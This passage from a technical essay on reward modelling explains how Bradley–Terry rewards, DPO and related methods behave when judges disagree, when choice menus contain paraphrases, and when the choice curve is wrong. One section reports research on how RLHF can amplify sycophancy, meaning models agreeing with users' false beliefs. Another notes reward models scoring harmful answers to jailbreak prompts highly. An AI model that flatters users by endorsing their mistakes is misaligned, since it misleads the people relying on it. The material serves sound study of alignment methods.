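where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the size of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution as

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / τ)

A person who starts from default probabilities and finds deliberation effortful chooses by the same formula, with β in place of 1/τ. When τ is small, training makes even a mild preference decisive. If judges pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by 1. Training then multiplies the odds that the model writes A rather than B by 2.7 if τ = 1 and by 22,000 if τ = 0.1.

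Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives

reward = τ × log(new probability / original probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them. If we call log(new probability / original probability) an answer's shift, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (shift of chosen answer − shift of rejected answer))))

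DPO replaces two stages of training with one, but it makes the same assumption about the judges as the two-stage method. Both methods give each answer a single reward, so they assume that the odds of judges preferring answer A to answer C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C.

### Ten ways to say the same thing

Paraphrases cause the same problem as buses in different colours. If a menu contains ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer of equal value, Luce's rule predicts that judges will pick a paraphrase 91% of the time, while judges who care only about content would do so half the time.

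Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) work out in *RLHF and IIA* how the assumption affects training. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about the phrasing. If the judges choose among two paraphrases of the popular answer and one unpopular answer, each paraphrase gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular answer gets 40%. The reward model fits these shares by giving the unpopular answer a reward that is higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29, so the language model learns to write what most judges like less. If the judges had seen just one answer of each kind, the popular one would have received the higher reward, by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

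More generally, the popular kind gets the higher reward only if judges pick it more often than random picking would. Suppose the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each menu contains four of its answers. On menus that include both kinds, random picking would choose the popular kind 66% of the time, but judges choose it only 60% of the time, so it gets the lower reward. With two answers per menu, random picking would choose it 50% of the time, so it gets the higher reward. The incentive is perverse because a model that writes mostly popular answers fills the menus with them, which makes them look worse. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO fails under the same condition.

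The paper also tests this with real language models, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the judge and was told to look for information 70% of the time and brevity 30%. A reward model trained on pairs picked the judge's choice in about 70% of test comparisons. Another, trained on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, did so in less than 50%. On those menus, the judge still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but picking at random would have done so 75% of the time. The experiment used one prompt, a simulated judge and a menu likely to produce the reversal, so it doesn't show how often the reversal happens in practice.

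Developers can avoid the problem by collecting only pairwise comparisons. They can also ask judges to rank several answers and split each ranking into pairs, because the pairs that compare the two kinds of answer then show the true 60–40 division. The problem returns if developers train on people's choices among several suggestions, as in Xu and colleagues' example of customer-service workers choosing among replies that a model has drafted.

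Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a model's answers reflect the variety of people's preferences, treats the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's strength in Luce's rule. In the example, each popular answer should be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With ten ways to phrase each kind, the model writes the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. If the unpopular kind has 100 phrasings and the popular kind still has ten, the model writes the popular kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because longer texts have more paraphrases.

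RLHF and DPO with pairs avoid this problem because they multiply the original model's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. If the original model wrote one of the ten paraphrases half the time and the different answer the other half, equal rewards leave that balance unchanged.

### Judges who disagree

Developers usually pool the choices of many judges and fit a single reward to them. Suppose 51 of 100 judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Every judge is perfectly consistent, and all three pairs come up equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins and the rewards that best fit these choices, with A's reward set to zero.

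| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to B and to C, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that judges will pick B over A 67% of the time, but they do so 49% of the time. With τ = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of writing B rather than A by more than a thousand.

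Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. This is because the best fit predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had, just as McFadden's method matches predicted and observed travelling times. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have had more wins.

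In effect, the Borda count has each judge score an answer by the fraction of its rivals they rank below it. B gets half a point from each of the 51 judges and a full point from each of the other 49, while A gets a full point from each of the 51 and nothing from the 49. If the question is one of taste, B looks like a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 49 judges rank A last.

The compromise is harder to defend if the question has a correct answer and the majority knows that it is A. It also depends on which answers the developers happened to compare. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports this kind of reversal in a simulation. When the comparisons covered two answers, the model trained with RLHF almost always gave the one the majority preferred. When a third was added, it almost always gave the other of the original two.

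The alternative in that paper is to give answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of answering would beat it more than half the time. This is a maximal lottery, and in the simulation it kept choosing the majority's favourite after the third answer was added. Maximal lotteries don't satisfy IIA in general, although the paper concludes that they do. In rock-paper-scissors, the lottery always picks paper when rock is the only other option, but once scissors is added it picks each a third of the time, so rock becomes as likely as paper. In the example with 100 judges, a maximal lottery would always give A, which 49 of them rank last.

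The Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly each judge prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of judges would vote against it. If users rated the answers on a common scale and the developers averaged the ratings, the chatbot would mention the grants.

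Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But the Bradley–Terry fit does recover it if judges' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on the distribution's shape. The errors therefore come from disagreement about particular answers, as with the grants. Judges who care a lot can't express that in a single comparison, but they can change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 judges who favour A reported the ranking A, C, B, the average win rates would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A would win. Paid judges have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a chatbot's behaviour might.

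Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured disagreement in a public data set in which some judges picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% when they pooled the two. A second version of the method gave lower figures (63%, 53% and 41%), so the drop after pooling is better evidence of disagreement than the individual percentages.

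Pooling affected how the reward models scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for one trained on the pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that judges might disagree about. The better version of this method lowered the figure to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on the pooled data.

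### When the curve is wrong

The logistic curve can also produce a wrong ranking when all the judges agree about what is better. Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D, and judges pick the worse one 27% of the time, however large the difference. Developers compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The better answer wins 73% of the time in each pair, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 on the logistic curve. Adding up the gaps puts A at 1 above D and B at 2 above D, so B gets a higher reward than A. More comparisons of the same three pairs would not correct this.

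Comparing all six pairs equally often would put the rewards in the right order, as long as the judges' choices follow a curve that rises with the difference in value. The better of any two answers then has at least as good a chance against each of the remaining answers and wins more often when the two are compared, so it has the higher average win rate. By the Borda result, it also gets the higher reward. The gaps between the rewards can still be the wrong size.

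Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, construct an example in which judges appear to prefer one kind of answer but the fitted reward favors the other. A user has stated a false belief. Answers *a* and *b* agree with it, while *c* and *d* correct it. The original model writes the four answers 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often judges pick an agreeing answer over a correction.

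| | Against *c* | Against *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 41% | 13% |
| *b* | 36% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues measure the judges' bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreement, weighting each pair of answers by how often the model writes them. The average is +0.32, which suggests judges favour agreement. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are on average 0.07 lower for the agreeing answers, so training with a weak push towards high reward would make the model agree less.

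The wrong curve is not the only problem in this example. A majority prefers *b* to *d*, *d* to *c* and *c* to *b*, so no reward could reproduce even the majority choices, whatever curve the developers used. It is also debatable whether the judges favour agreement. With the same weighting, they pick the agreeing answer 48% of the time. The average of the logarithms is positive only because *b* beats *d* so heavily. The fitted reward largely does not capture this, predicting that *b* will win 58% of those comparisons instead of 98%. It therefore leads to the same conclusion as the simple count of choices.

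Shapira and colleagues prove that a conflict like this can't arise if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. If all the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any bias above 0.22 guarantees a higher average reward for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased agreement with the mistake on these prompts and reduced it on the rest. They attribute the bias to what judges prefer rather than to a fault in fitting the reward. If they are right, a better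 curve wouldn't remove it, because the reward model would be accurately learning a systematic error in the judges' preferences.

### Is the right order enough?

A reward model can be wrong about the size of every difference in reward between answers and still be useful. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it only needs to put the answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They show that the Bradley–Terry model has this property, and propose an alternative that uses ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether an answer will win a comparison. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups, with six language models and two data sets.

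The argument works well when a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, since that choice depends only on the order of the rewards. It works less well for RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model, where the new probabilities depend on exp(reward / τ). If one answer's reward is higher by 1 and τ = 0.5, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 7.4. If the reward model doubles the gap, the factor is 55, even though the order is the same.

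The argument also works only if a right order exists. When judges disagree, an answer's chance of winning against a random rival is its Borda score, so a classifier that predicts wins would still put B first in the example with 100 judges.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, offer guarantees that don't require judges to follow the Bradley–Terry model and that allow any probability of preferring one answer to another. They ask whether lowering the training loss also reduces the share of comparisons the model orders wrongly, and prove that this isn't guaranteed for neural networks trained with the usual losses, including DPO's.

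The proof uses two answers so similar that the network can give them only slightly different scores. Suppose judges always prefer the first, but the scores can differ by at most 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688. A network that scores both answers the same has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as low, even though it hasn't learned which answer judges prefer.

Mohri and Zhong show that requiring the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by a margin restores a guarantee. A fixed margin would force the network to separate answers that mean nearly the same thing, so they make the margin larger for pairs that differ more in meaning. In their experiments, a version of DPO with this margin won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The negative theorem relies on pairs where the wrong order does little harm, so it is less worrying than it sounds.

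The right order also depends on the goal. In the example with 100 judges, the order A, B, C contradicts 32.7% of the comparisons, while B, A, C, the order of the fitted rewards, contradicts 33.3%. A learner that minimised the share of contradicted comparisons would therefore put A first. Both orders are consistent with the judges' preferences, but they use different measures of what the group wants.

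### Do models with fewer assumptions do better?

Raheja and Pochhi write that human preferences contain cycles and that judges differ, but they give no figures for how common cycles are. Many preference data sets can't be used to measure this. A cycle involves at least three answers to the same prompt, so a data set with only one pair per prompt can't contain any.

Anonymous comparisons of pairs also don't show how judges disagree. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half its comparisons with each rival. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if the judges have no preference. The natural compromise is B in the first case and A in the second, but the comparisons look the same in both. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of pairs can't identify hidden groups of judges, and that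 rankings of three or more answers are necessary. This limits methods that fit a separate reward to each group, unless the developers know which judge made each comparison and collect several from each.

Reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores relax the assumption in another way. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), each answer has a probability of receiving each of a set of whole-number ratings. A rating is drawn for each answer, and the higher one wins. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version, with Gumbel noise. With whole-number ratings, the model can represent a cycle. Suppose A is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, B to get 1, 6 or 8, and C to get 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Average scores would not show this cycle, because all three answers average 5.

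The paper reports improvements in accuracy of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but many of the models it compares were built on different language models, so the improvement can't all be credited to the ratings. On the benchmark of human preferences, a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters got the best score in the main comparison, 68.3%. The best version of the new method scored 65.3%, though it was built on a model with 72 billion parameters.

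General preference models read both answers together and predict which one a judge will pick, instead of giving each answer a single score. They can therefore represent any pattern of choices between pairs, including cycles. Since there is no score to maximise, developers can instead train the language model to win at least half the time against any other model, an approach called Nash learning from human feedback. Its solution is a maximal lottery, so it shares that rule's strengths and weaknesses.

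The comparison in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a 27-billion-parameter model that takes both answers as input together, so it offers a rough test of whether the single score reduces accuracy.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Reads both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 64.8% |
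| RMB | 57.9% | 58.2% |

The model that reads both answers did clearly better only on Reward Bench, which the paper leaves out of one of its averages because some models had probably seen the test data. On the other three benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 64.3% and the other model 62.9%. This contrasts with Peterson and colleagues' experiment on gambles, where networks that considered both options together predicted choices better. But the benchmark comparison includes only one model of each kind, and accuracy at picking the winning answer doesn't test the size of the gaps between rewards, which also affects what a language model learns from them.
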